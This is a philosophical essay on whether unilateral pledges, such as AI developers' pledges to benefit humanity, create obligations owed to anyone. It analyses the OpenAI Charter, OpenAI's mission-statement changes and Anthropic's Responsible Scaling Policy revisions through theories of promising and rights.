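# Whether Unilateral Pledges to Humanity Create Obligations Owed to Anyone

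## Promises, claim rights and duties owed to someone

A man who promises a friend that he will help her move house on Saturday owes her that help, and he wrongs her if he stays in bed. If he had only resolved privately to help, she would need the help just as much and he might have just as good a reason to give it, but he would not owe it to her. Staying in bed might then show that he is lazy or changeable, but she would have no complaint against him.

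Philosophers and lawyers have long tried to explain that difference, usually by considering one person who makes a promise and another who accepts it. Public pledges fit this model less well. Several AI developers have declared that their work will benefit all of humanity, but nobody asked people whether they accepted these pledges, and most never heard them. Whether a developer owes them anything because of its pledge depends on what it means to owe something to someone, and ordinary promises are the clearest cases.

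### Directed obligations and claim rights

A person who makes a promise (the promisor) takes on a directed obligation to the person he makes it to (the promisee). A directed obligation is a duty owed to a particular party, and breaching it wrongs that party. Darwall (2013), in *Bipolar Obligation*, calls such duties "bipolar" because they have two poles, an obligor who must act and an obligee to whom he owes the action.

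Other duties may bind someone without being owed to anyone. Darwall's tentative examples are duties not to destroy beauty wantonly and not to foul the environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) gives the example of affluent people's duty to donate some of their wealth to charity, which they owe to no specific person. Someone who neglects an undirected duty like these acts wrongly without wronging anyone. The man with the private resolution has only an undirected reason to help, not a duty, though he may be foolish to ignore it.

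Darwall holds that an act that wrongs someone is also wrong, at least other things being equal, but that an act can be wrong without wronging anyone. So a critic who shows that a company acted wrongly in abandoning its pledge has not yet shown that the company owed it to the public to keep the pledge.

The counterpart of a directed obligation is a claim right, a right that another party do something or refrain from it. The American legal theorist Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, complained that lawyers used the word "right" indiscriminately for several different legal relations. For the strict sense he suggested "claim". If X has a right that Y stay off X's land, he explained, then Y has a duty toward X to stay off, and the two statements are equivalent. In general, A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A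 to do it. (Some philosophers now doubt that every directed duty brings a claim with it.)

Hohfeld set out three further pairs alongside claim and duty, and all four turn up in a simple promise.

| One party has | The other party has | In the promise to help with the move |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Duty | She has a claim that he come on Saturday, and he has a duty to her to come |
| Privilege | No-right | Before he promised he was free to stay at home, and she had no claim that he do otherwise |
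| Power | Liability | She can cancel his duty by telling him not to bother |
| Immunity | Disability | He cannot cancel his duty by changing his mind |

Promising is the use of a power, since the promisor gives the promisee a claim that she did not have before. She in turn has the power to cancel his duty, which is called release. The power of release explains why a private resolution binds so weakly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes Thomas Hobbes's argument that whoever can bind can also release, so a man bound only to himself is not bound. A few recent philosophers, including Connie Rosati, defend promises to oneself, but they must first answer Hobbes's objection.

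### What a promisee can do and a bystander cannot

Besides releasing the promisor, a promisee can insist that he perform, complain if he does not, expect an apology, and forgive him or decline to. Darwall treats the standing to do these things as the distinguishing feature of the relation between obligor and obligee.

The claim created by a promise belongs to the person who was promised, who may not be the person who stands to gain. Roth (2020), in *Directed Duty, Practical Intimacy, and Legal Wronging*, imagines that he promises a man to look in on the man's elderly parents. The visit is to be a surprise, so the parents are not counting on it. If Roth never turns up, the parents languish unvisited and the son is only mildly annoyed, but Roth has wronged the son. The son could have told him not to go, and can forgive him for not going. The parents had no claim to the visit, even though they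 would have gained the most from it.

Hedahl (2013), in *The Significance of a Duty's Direction*, makes a similar point with an example in which he has promised his couch to Lauren. Lauren has promised to give her old couch to Greg, who has none, if she gets Hedahl's. Greg may need a couch more than anybody, but Hedahl owes his couch only to Lauren, because a duty of this kind is not also owed to others who depend on its being kept. By the same reasoning, a company that promised its investors to benefit everyone would owe that promise to its investors, and the rest of the world would be in the position of Greg or the elderly parents. If the public has its own claim, that claim must rest on something other than the size of the public's stake.

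Bystanders can still object to a broken promise, because promise-keeping is a moral matter. Anyone who knows that Roth broke his word to the son may reasonably criticise him for it. Roth sees this as a difficulty for any theory that defines a directed duty by somebody's standing to complain, because if everybody has that standing, the duty no longer seems to be owed to anyone in particular. Darwall replies by distinguishing two kinds of authority. Every member of the moral community shares a representative authority to hold people to their moral obligations. The obligee also has an individual authority to hold the obligor to account, and she may choose whether to use it.

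Hedahl doubts that the distinction explains enough. He grants that demanding something as one's due differs intuitively from demanding that another person do what morality requires. But if the obligee's extra authority is merely the power to waive the duty, Darwall's theory reduces to an older one that defines rights by such powers, and if it is more than that, it still needs to be explained. Hedahl suggests that the obligee has a say in priorities: how much the act matters to her has a special bearing on how much it should matter to the person who owes it. Roth, Darwall and Hedahl all accept that promisees and bystanders stand in different positions, but they disagree about what explains the difference.

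Because of this distinction, public indignation at a broken pledge to humanity is weak evidence that the public holds a claim. Journalists, former employees and ordinary citizens may be right to denounce a developer that breaks its pledge, but representative authority would be enough to justify their criticism.

Directedness also affects how the promisor may reason. Roth might do more good by spending the afternoon canvassing to get out the vote, but he thinks this cannot simply override what he owes the son. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, would say that the promise gives him an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a promise to check on someone's houseplants. The promisor may not count the fact that he cannot be bothered, though more serious considerations may still excuse him. Directed duties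 can also conflict, as Hedahl notes, such as when a parent has made matching promises to two children and cannot keep both. Still, a developer with only an undirected reason to benefit humanity could drop a beneficial plan whenever it found a better use for its money. If it owed the plan to somebody, it would need that person's release or a much stronger excuse.

Some moral theories have no place for duties owed to someone at the fundamental level. A rule consequentialist, who judges acts by the rules whose general adoption would have the best results, can recommend a practice in which promisees demand performance and grant release, and will say that it is wrong to flout so useful a practice. On Darwall's reading, though, that wrong is a breach of an undirected duty to follow the rules, and the promisee's claim has no moral force of its own. For anyone who takes this rule consequentialist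 view, humanity is not a special case, since even the friend with the boxes is owed nothing at the fundamental level.

### Control or benefit

Hohfeld's scheme pairs each claim with a duty, but it provides no way to tell whose claim a given duty corresponds to, a gap identified in Pomona College course notes on the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Two theories of rights offer competing answers. In *The nature of rights*, Wenar (2005) summarizes one side as holding that rights allocate domains of freedom and the other as holding that they defend well-being.

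Hart's answer is the will theory, which says that the holder of a right is whoever controls the duty. Hart called such a person "a small scale sovereign". Hedahl lists the three powers Hart had in mind: to waive the duty or leave it in force, to enforce it or not after a breach, and to waive any compensation then due. The theory fits promises very well. In a 1955 essay, Hart described the promisee as having temporary authority over the promisor's will in one specific matter. This fits the friend who can say on Friday night that she has found a van and needs nobody. The theory does worse with rights that nobody can waive. Most people think they have a right not to be enslaved, and few think they could waive it.

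According to the interest theory, the duty exists for the right-holder's sake. Raz, in *Nature of Rights*, says that someone has a right if they are capable of having rights and some aspect of their well-being is, other things being equal, a sufficient reason for holding another party to be under a duty. A promisee qualifies through her interest in the promise being kept, or perhaps through a more general interest in being able to form voluntary bonds with others. But a person can have a strong interest in something without having a right to it. A woman may care a great deal whether the lottery pays out on her husband's winning ticket without having any right that it pay him. Raz also noticed that a person can have a right that their own interest is too slight to justify. A journalist has a right to protect his sources, for example, which Raz justified by appealing to the public's interest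 in an independent press. Frances Kamm objected that if other people's interests justify the right, the journalist's own interest is not the sufficient reason that the definition requires.

The will theory and the interest theory disagree about infants. A baby cannot waive a duty, enforce one or forgo compensation, so under the will theory it has no rights, not even a right against torture. Hart accepted this, and thought that babies and animals could benefit from other people's duties without holding rights. On this view, an adult who hurts a baby does something terrible without violating any right of the baby's. Under the interest theory, the baby's suffering is reason enough for a duty owed to the baby, which is much closer to what most people believe. Will theorists have tried to answer that parents exercise control on the infant's behalf, but they have struggled to explain, without arguing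 in a circle, why that control belongs to the infant rather than the parents. Humanity is similar in some ways. People everywhere have a large interest in how AI turns out, but there is no obvious procedure by which all of them together could waive a duty.

### Predictions, intentions, threats and vows

The friend might expect help on Saturday even without a promise. If the man tells her he will probably be free, he has made a prediction, and if it turns out false, he was mistaken. If he says he is planning to come, he has stated an intention, which he is free to change. He may owe her a warning if he knows she has arranged nothing else, but a duty to warn her is much less than a duty to carry her boxes.

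A threat can create as firm an expectation as any promise. If a man threatens to report a woman's dog to the landlord unless she lends him her car, she may be certain that he means it, but she has no right to have him carry out the threat and would much prefer that he didn't. Critics use such cases against theories that base promising on expectation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that if a promisor is bound merely because he caused someone to expect something, it becomes hard to distinguish promises from advice, warnings and threats.

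Vows are harder to separate from promises because the person who takes a vow does bind himself. A vow is a solemn commitment that gives no other human being a claim to its performance. Thomas Aquinas understood it as a promise made to God, so it had a promisee, though not a human one. Some recent philosophers leave out the promisee. Alida Liberman treats vows as a kind of resolution with no counterparty. Kyle Fruh reaches a similar view of oaths after considering to whom a standard oath might be directed and finding each candidate implausible. A person who breaks such a commitment may have failed at something very important, but he owes no one in particular an apology.

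The words people use do not settle which of these they have done. Couples speak of wedding vows, but most would probably say that they had promised each other something. Elizabeth Brake argues that wedding vows cannot be promises, since divorce would then be promise-breaking, though other philosophers have disagreed. The word "pledge" is no more exact. A pledge to humanity is a public statement by one party that it will act for everyone's benefit, made without any reply from the people addressed. It might be a promise, a vow, or only an announcement of intentions in elevated language.

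### Why promises bind

David Hume thought it mysterious that a person could create a moral obligation just by willing it, and compared the feat to transubstantiation. Philosophers have since offered four main kinds of explanation:

- Normative power theories hold that a promisor binds himself directly, by using an ability to create obligations through declaring that he does so.
- Expectation theories hold that he must perform because he has deliberately led the promisee to count on him.
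- Convention theories derive his duty from the social practice of promising, whose rules he has invoked and ought to uphold.
- Joint commitment theories hold that promisor and promisee together commit themselves to a plan in which the promisor does the promised thing.

Most versions also require something of the promisee, though they differ on whether she must hear the promise, believe it, accept it or merely not reject it. Judith Jarvis Thomson named this contribution "uptake". The differences seldom matter between friends, who hear, believe and accept a promise within seconds, but they matter a great deal for a pledge to humanity, because most of the people concerned have done none of these things. Suppose a developer pledges to act for everyone's benefit and later does not. Does the breach wrong anyone, and if so, whom?

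## What AI developers have pledged to humanity

A developer can break a pledge only if the pledge's wording committed it to something. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published statements about benefiting humanity and have since rewritten some of them, so the exact wording matters.

### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It published a short Charter in April 2018. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the text had not changed since at least March 2019. The Charter begins with OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI said it would try to build such systems itself, but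 would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve the same result.

OpenAI then turns from its mission to its conduct, with the words "we commit to the following principles". It commits itself to use any influence it gains over the deployment of AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. It adds: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." (A fiduciary is, roughly, someone who must act in another party's interests.)

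The most specific commitment concerns a race between developers that leaves no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits "to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details in case-by-case agreements, but suggests that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

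### How OpenAI's wording changed

As a nonprofit, OpenAI has had to describe its mission in its tax return every year. The US tax authority can use this description to judge whether an organisation still deserves its tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the returns for 2016 to 2024.

| Tax year | Wording of the mission |
|---|---|
| 2016 | OpenAI aims to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", and wants to share its plans openly |
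| 2018 | The sentence about sharing plans disappears |
| 2020 | "As a whole" disappears |
| 2021 | OpenAI now means to develop and deploy safe AI itself, where before it wanted to help the world build it |
| 2022 | The AI that OpenAI builds is to be AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | A single sentence remains: the mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

Until 2024 every version also described OpenAI as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, argued in The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* that by dropping this phrase and the word "safely" OpenAI signalled that profits now came before safety. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the words had changed "to serve the same goal". That explanation has some support,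 since the sentence in the 2024 return is the mission sentence from the 2018 Charter, where the next sentence still refers to "safe and beneficial AGI", but the phrase about financial return does not appear in the Charter.

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles*, a statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026). Altman kept the mission sentence and set out five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He left out the clause on stopping and assisting. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, the journalist Anna Desmarais (2026) reported the omission under a heading to the effect that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

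That heading went further than the evidence. Altman's text contains no mention of the Charter, let alone a withdrawal of it, and OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026 with the clause in place. Altman also wrote that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". If OpenAI meant to abandon the clause, it did so without the openness that Altman was promising in the same text. If it did not, the clause remains in force beside a newer statement that omits it. (Whether anyone outside the company could have released OpenAI from the clause is a separate question.)

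### Anthropic's pledges

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a kind of company that commits to balancing its shareholders' interests with a public good. In its 2021 certificate of incorporation, which Willison quotes in a further note, the company defined that good as developing advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replaced that phrase with "the long term benefit of humanity".

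Anthropic made a more exact pledge in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safeguards to how dangerous a model's capabilities were. The announcement, reproduced in the forum post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, described it as "a series of technical and organizational protocols". The original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's scaling outpaced its safety work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used stronger language, calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

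Anthropic gave up that pledge on 24 February 2026, when it adopted *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Under the old policy, Anthropic would have stopped training if a model reached a certain threshold, unless the company could be sure of safety. The new policy allows more flexible responses, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

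GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives two reasons for the change. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers might take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would bring burdensome measures or even a pause. Anthropic still makes some commitments. Version 3.0 has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors", and so does *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

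In October, Anthropic pledged in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) to commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. It would add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, but only at the board's discretion. The Straits Times, in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*, reported that Anthropic had not yet disclosed the baseline and would give details of the fund's governance later.

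Days later Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing, which defines "Company Purpose" as developing AI for humanity's benefit. The term appears 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The prospectus also contains the sentence "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose".

### Commitments and forecasts

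A mission statement names a purpose. A hospital whose mission is to end malaria has not promised any patient that malaria will end. Likewise, a company whose mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone has not promised anyone that they will benefit.

The Charter does more than name a purpose, and its drafting suggests that OpenAI chose the word "commit" with some care. For example, OpenAI writes that it is committed to providing public goods that help society on the way to AGI. It then says that these "today" include publishing most of its AI research, but that it expects safety and security concerns to reduce what it publishes. If OpenAI later published fewer papers, readers could hardly accuse it of breaking its word. OpenAI left itself room on publishing by including a forecast, but it did not include one about stopping competition.

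*Our principles* comes closest to the old clause with a forecast. Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". Much of the rest consists of beliefs, wants and goals. One exception is his statement that OpenAI will resist AI's tendency to concentrate power in a few hands, which reads as a loose commitment.

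OpenAI's sentence about its fiduciary duty is harder to classify. It describes the duty as one that already exists, and describing a duty does not create it. A man who says he has a duty to his neighbours may be wrong. But a company that says this about itself on its own website seems to be accepting the duty as well as describing it, and readers could reasonably hold the company to it.

Whether a statement is a pledge can also depend on who "we" refers to. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman write that "we must preserve individual agency, freedom, and humanity's control over its own future". If "we" means OpenAI, the sentence comes close to a pledge. If it means people in general, which fits the passage at least as well, the sentence is an exhortation, and exhorting people does not make a promise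 on their behalf.

Even a speaker who uses the word "commit" may not have promised anything. A woman can be committed to running every morning without having promised anyone that she will. Anthropic's phrase "a public commitment" is similarly ambiguous, since it could mean a commitment made to the public or one made in public.

### Promisees and beneficiaries

The mission sentence makes humanity the beneficiary ("benefits all of humanity"). This puts humanity in no better position than the elderly parents in Roth's example, who had no claim to the visit that Roth promised their son.

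Some of the texts have an obvious audience other than humanity. OpenAI writes its tax return for the tax authority. Anthropic writes its prospectus for people who may buy its shares, and addresses them as "you" when it says it can give no assurance. The Charter never uses "you". Under its clause on stopping and assisting, OpenAI would help the rival project and work out the terms with that project. If the clause is a promise, the rival seems a more natural promisee than the public, although no particular rival could have been the promisee in 2018, when nobody knew which project it would be.

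The fiduciary sentence is the only one that describes OpenAI as owing humanity something. Reading the Charter as a promise to humanity therefore depends heavily on that sentence, and on taking it to govern the commitments around it. This reading is reasonable, since OpenAI put the sentence directly after its commitment to use its influence for the benefit of all. But a company can owe someone a duty of care without having promised them everything it says it will do.

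### What would count as a breach

Read literally, "benefits all of humanity" is a standard that AGI would fail if it left a single person worse off. A looser reading demands almost nothing, since a technology as widely used as AI will do most people some good. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026) reports that experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. A pledger that both chooses and applies the measure is unlikely to conclude that it has broken its pledge.

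OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, which had money at stake, included a provision under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison points out that such an agreement needs a more concrete definition of AGI than the Charter's. He cites a 2024 report that the two companies had settled on a financial test, under which AGI would arrive when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. In 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. By April 2026 they had apparently dropped the provision, as the parties to an agreement may do. OpenAI's pledge to the public also refers to AGI, but the public had no part in defining it and no panel to consult.

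A vague promise can still be binding. Someone who promises to take good care of a neighbour's dog has not said how long the walks will be, but he plainly breaks his promise if he leaves it locked in a car all day. The clause on stopping and assisting is similarly vague, since "value-aligned" is open to argument and the two-year trigger is only an example of what the condition "might be". But OpenAI would break its promise on any reading of the clause if it accepted that a rival met every condition and still kept competing with that rival.

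Anthropic's old policy was more definite. Training or deploying a catastrophically dangerous model without safeguards would have breached it, although Anthropic judged for itself when a model had become that dangerous. The pledge of 5% of shares is more definite still, but it also has the plainest conditions of any of the pledges. Anthropic will wholly own the fund, and says only that the fund "might explore" donations to nonprofits or payments to particular populations. A shortfall in the percentage would therefore be much easier to detect than who had gone without because of it.

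### What the pledgers could deliver

People do not usually promise what they cannot bring about. Whether AGI benefits everyone will depend on governments, competitors and users as well as on the company that builds it, so OpenAI could not have ensured that result if it had promised it. Much of the Charter instead promises effort, which OpenAI can control. OpenAI "will attempt" to build safe AGI and will "diligently act" to minimise conflicts of interest. It can also stop competing with a rival on its own, but it can assist the rival only if the rival accepts the help.

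Alida Liberman, writing about election campaigns, argues that people may properly make a promise that outside events could prevent them from keeping, but that a promise made despite doubts about their own resolve is likely to be unrealistic or in bad faith. The stockholder vote on Anthropic's shares is an outside event, so uncertainty about it need not rule out a promise.

The pledge to pause is a harder case. Anthropic could have paused training whatever its competitors did, though their progress made a pause more damaging to the company and, in its view, less useful. If the company suspected in 2023 that it would not pause while others raced ahead, then on Liberman's view it should not have promised to. Its defenders can answer that its resolve never weakened and that it changed its mind about whether pausing would make anyone safer. That would be a good reason to revise a plan but a weaker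 reason to abandon a promise, because a promise is supposed to hold even after the promisor comes to prefer something else.

### Companies as promisors

Companies make binding agreements, such as OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, and the people who deal with them rely on these agreements outlasting the managers who signed them. It would be odd if OpenAI could owe Microsoft what it had agreed to do but could not make a promise to anyone else.

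It is unclear whether a company that makes a promise can owe anyone a moral duty as well as a legal one. Julian Jonker, a business ethicist at the Wharton School, told Knowledge at Wharton that directed duties, which are owed to someone, belong to a practice of accountability consisting of blame, apology, redress and forgiveness. He thinks a company can hold rights only if it takes part in this practice and can have an interest in other people recognising its interests. The second condition is demanding, but it applies to what others owe companies. To make a promise, a company needs only to be answerable for it, and companies do apologise, pay compensation and change their conduct in response to complaints. Jonker does not claim to have settled whether companies are moral agents, and those who think only individuals can be blamed will say that the promise, if there was one, belonged to the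 directors who approved it.

If OpenAI made a promise in 2018, it is not obvious which organisation now has to keep it. The nonprofit that published the Charter still exists as the OpenAI Foundation, but since a 2025 restructuring the business has belonged to a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Gioino reports that the Foundation owns 26% of the corporation and Microsoft owns 27%. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, describes an agreement with California's attorney general under which the Foundation kept control despite its minority stake. The critics complain that the two boards have almost the same members, since nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on both.

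A promise does not ordinarily pass to whoever takes over the promisor's property. If a man promises to drive his friend to the airport and then sells his car to his brother, the brother does not owe the friend a ride. But OpenAI's restructuring was less like a sale, because the nonprofit still controls the company that now runs the business. The nonprofit still owes whatever it owed before, and it can keep its word by directing that company. If it promised to stop competing, it must now make sure that OpenAI Group stops.

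OpenAI Group may also have taken on part of the pledge. The mission sentence appears again, together with Altman's five principles, in the public policy agenda that OpenAI published in June 2026, after the restructuring. Repeating the mission is weak evidence that the company took on every earlier commitment, but it has also left the Charter on its website, which is stronger evidence. Anthropic's case is simpler because the same company made and revised its pledges. Its listing will bring in new shareholders, but a special share will give its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes, according to the Los Angeles Times.

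### Promises or mission statements

The most direct debate about whether a developer broke a promise concerns Anthropic's pledge to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the revised policy, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had specifically warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", as Ulysses did to resist the Sirens.

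One reader replied in the comments on the LessWrong copy of the post that this impression had come from Anthropic. He wrote that he had asked its employees about the policy because he thought the company was already breaking a promise, and that they had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy did bind the company in this way. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now disregard safety commitments from AI laboratories.

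These critics have a good case for calling the policy a promise. Anthropic used the language of commitment in a formal document about its own conduct. It named something it could do, and others could tell if it failed to do it. A company that publishes such a document presumably wants people to rely on it. The conversations with employees support a narrower claim. If an employee with the authority to speak for Anthropic assured the commenter that it would pause, the company may have made a promise to him, but that assurance would not be a promise to people outside the conversation.

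Karnofsky's point about revision is the best evidence on the other side. Hobbes's objection to promises to oneself seems to apply to a company that may rewrite its commitment whenever it chooses. But the company must still follow its policy until it revises it. Until February 2026, Anthropic would have broken its word if it had secretly trained a dangerous model without the safeguards. On this reading, Anthropic promised either to follow the policy or to announce that the policy had changed, and it kept that promise. Readers who never saw the warning about revision may feel misled, and some may have been, but the warning was part of the pledge.

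The Charter contains no general warning of this kind. OpenAI left the details of the clause on stopping and assisting to later agreements but did not reserve a right to delete it, so the clause is more like a promise than its loose trigger suggests. The mission sentence is much less like a promise, because it names a result that OpenAI cannot secure alone and gives no standard for judging whether it has failed. OpenAI could keep its word by trying to benefit all of humanity, even if it fell far short.

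## The view that declaring a pledge is enough to bind

OpenAI published its Charter without waiting for anyone to reply. If the Charter's commitments are promises, normative power theories offer the public its best chance of having a claim under them. On these theories, a promisor's declaration binds him even if it relies on no social custom and creates no expectations, much as an owner can give away a book by saying "it's yours".

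### Hume's puzzle and the example of consent

Most duties arise from something that has happened in the world. A driver who dents a parked car owes its owner a repair. A man who promises to wash the car owes the owner a wash, even though he has changed nothing about the car. Hume concluded that an act of will could not create such a duty by itself. He thought that people invented promising because strangers with little natural generosity needed a way to secure one another's help.

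Shiffrin (2007), in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, doubts that there is much of a puzzle, because consent changes people's duties in the same way every day. A patient who agrees to an examination permits what would otherwise be an assault, and a tenant who tells a worker to come in permits what would otherwise be a trespass. Each changes the moral situation simply by expressing her will, and each takes on small duties of her own, such as telling the other person if she changes her mind.

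Shiffrin argues that control over our own bodies and homes would not be worth having without the power to consent. Without that power, a person could keep others out but could never embrace a friend or let a dentist fill a tooth. She grants that consent differs from promising. People can usually withdraw consent, and it mainly gives someone else a permission, whereas a promise gives the promisor a duty that he cannot cancel. But she does not think these differences make creating a duty by declaration any stranger than creating a permission that way.

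Consent can also apply to people who never respond to it. A farmer who puts up a sign welcoming walkers permits them all to cross his field, including those who arrive by another path and never see the sign. If he can give strangers permission this way, perhaps a company can give strangers a claim against it by declaring a pledge.

Hobbes's distinction between renouncing and transferring a right, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, shows where the comparison may fail. A man renounces a right when he lays it down without caring who benefits, and transfers it when he intends the benefit for some certain person or persons. The farmer has done something close to renouncing, since he has only given up his objection to walkers. A promisor gives another person control over the promisor's conduct, which is closer to a transfer and seems to need a recipient. A pledge to humanity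 names everyone as a recipient, but a company could easily make one without having any certain person in mind.

### Hart on choice and Raz on value

Hart thought promising seemed mysterious only to philosophers who had misunderstood rights. On his account, rights concern how freedom to choose is distributed, and a promise changes that distribution by giving the promisee temporary authority. A man who promises to help his friend move house on Saturday creates a duty only by giving her some of his freedom to decide how to spend the day.

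Pomona College's *Hart on Natural Rights* agrees with Hart that promising makes sense only if the promisor was free to begin with, since nobody can hand over a choice he does not have. It disputes Hart's further conclusion that everyone must have an equal right to be free, arguing that people at different levels of a hierarchy can make promises to one another. If that is correct, the great inequality between a developer and an ordinary citizen does not prevent a promise between them. OpenAI was free in 2018 to compete with whomever it liked, so it had a choice to give away.

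Hart describes what a promise does, and Raz tried to explain why people can create obligations this way. Ronquist's draft paper *'Trust me'* quotes the principle that Raz defended in 1977. Roughly, if someone communicates that he is hereby taking on an obligation to another person and giving her a right to its performance, then he has that obligation and she has that right, unless she releases him. Raz accepted the principle because he thought it valuable for people to have this ability.

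In a later passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz compared promises with decisions. Someone who decides to write a symphony closes off other uses of her time, which makes possible a project that needs months of work. A promise similarly lets people cooperate and depend on one another. Raz called the benefit enhanced control of one's life. He allowed that institutions could have normative powers too, but said the value of those powers would need a somewhat different explanation, presumably because an institution has no life of its own to shape.

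Raz's theory therefore has room for a company as promisor, but why a company should have the power to bind itself still needs explaining. A defender of Raz could argue that the people receiving a pledge have more security if a developer can give up its freedom to change course, and that the developer can then obtain cooperation that a statement of plans would not win. However, a company could get much of this from contracts with governments or partners, so the defender would also have to show what a power to bind itself to everyone at once would add.

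Ronquist objects more generally that the value of a power does not show that anyone has it. She imagines a society in which no law or custom allows a promisee to sell her claim to someone else. Promises with saleable claims might be extremely useful there, but she thinks it would make no sense to say that people could make them until they had recognised such a power and put it into practice.

The same objection applies to pledges to humanity. It might be very useful if a company could bind itself to everyone by publishing a page on its website. That would be a reason to create such a power, perhaps by law, but poor evidence that OpenAI already had it in 2018. Shiffrin is not very worried by the corresponding objection to ordinary promises. She thinks that if people had a duty to create a practice of promising because decent relationships required it, her view would differ little from one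 that traces promises to convention. Conceding this doesn't weaken promises between friends, who already have the practice, but it might seriously weaken pledges to humanity, because the custom of companies promising things to the whole world is young, if it exists at all.

Murphy (2025), in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise, We'll Grant you All*, rejects natural normative powers altogether. According to Ronquist, Murphy has also argued that a broken promise does not primarily wrong the promisee. If Murphy is right, pledges to the public pose no special problem, since a friend's promise to help someone move does not create the kind of claim Hart described either.

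Raz came to think that he had claimed too much. In *Is There a Reason to Keep Promises?*, he set out what he called the bare reasons account, found difficulties with it and replaced it. As Ronquist summarises his later view, the value of being able to promise is not enough to explain why people must keep their promises, and a promise binds only if it serves the promisee's interests in some way. Faggion (2025), in *Promises as protected reasons*, takes from Raz's late work the idea that promising exists to offer "normative assurance" that the promisor will act. She uses it to explain why a promise also protects the promisor's reason to perform against competing reasons. A pledge to keep people safe from AI easily meets the requirement to serve their interests, but it may be harder to say how it offers assurance to somebody who has not heard it.

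### Owens on wanting authority

Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, asks what people get from a promise that they could not get from reliable information. He imagines a woman who will enjoy a party only if a certain man stays away. The man tells her he would love to go, but his doctor has said the side effects of a vaccine will keep him in bed for two days. This gives her very strong grounds to expect that he won't be there. But if the doctor is wrong, the man is free to go, perhaps after warning her. If he had instead reassured her by saying he intended to stay away, he might well have had a duty to do so.

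The woman lacks authority. Owens thinks that people often want, for its own sake, the right to decide what another person does, even if they already know what that person will do. Owens calls this an authority interest. It explains why somebody might happily say that he will drive a colleague home but refuse to promise. He expects to drive her, and he may expect her to release him whenever it would be reasonable, but he does not want the decision to be hers. On this theory, promising exists because it lets people give one another such authority.

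Owens gives some grounds for thinking that each of billions of people has an authority interest in what a developer does. He says that people seek authority over another person's act when their own decisions depend on it, and a student choosing a profession may well choose differently depending on what AI companies do over the next decade. Many people would also object to letting a few executives settle such matters, even if they trusted the executives to decide well. Like the man who would rather not promise a lift, they care about who has the authority to decide.

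But all these people would hold the authority at once. A passenger who has been promised a lift home decides alone whether the driver must take her. If OpenAI had promised everyone in the world that it would stop competing with a safer rival, each person could insist on it, but no one could release OpenAI on behalf of the rest. Each person would have a claim but very little control, so the promise would do little for her interest in deciding. Owens does not discuss this problem. He could reply that people value a vote in a national election even though a single vote almost never changes the result. But voters take part in a procedure that produces a decision, and OpenAI has not set one up.

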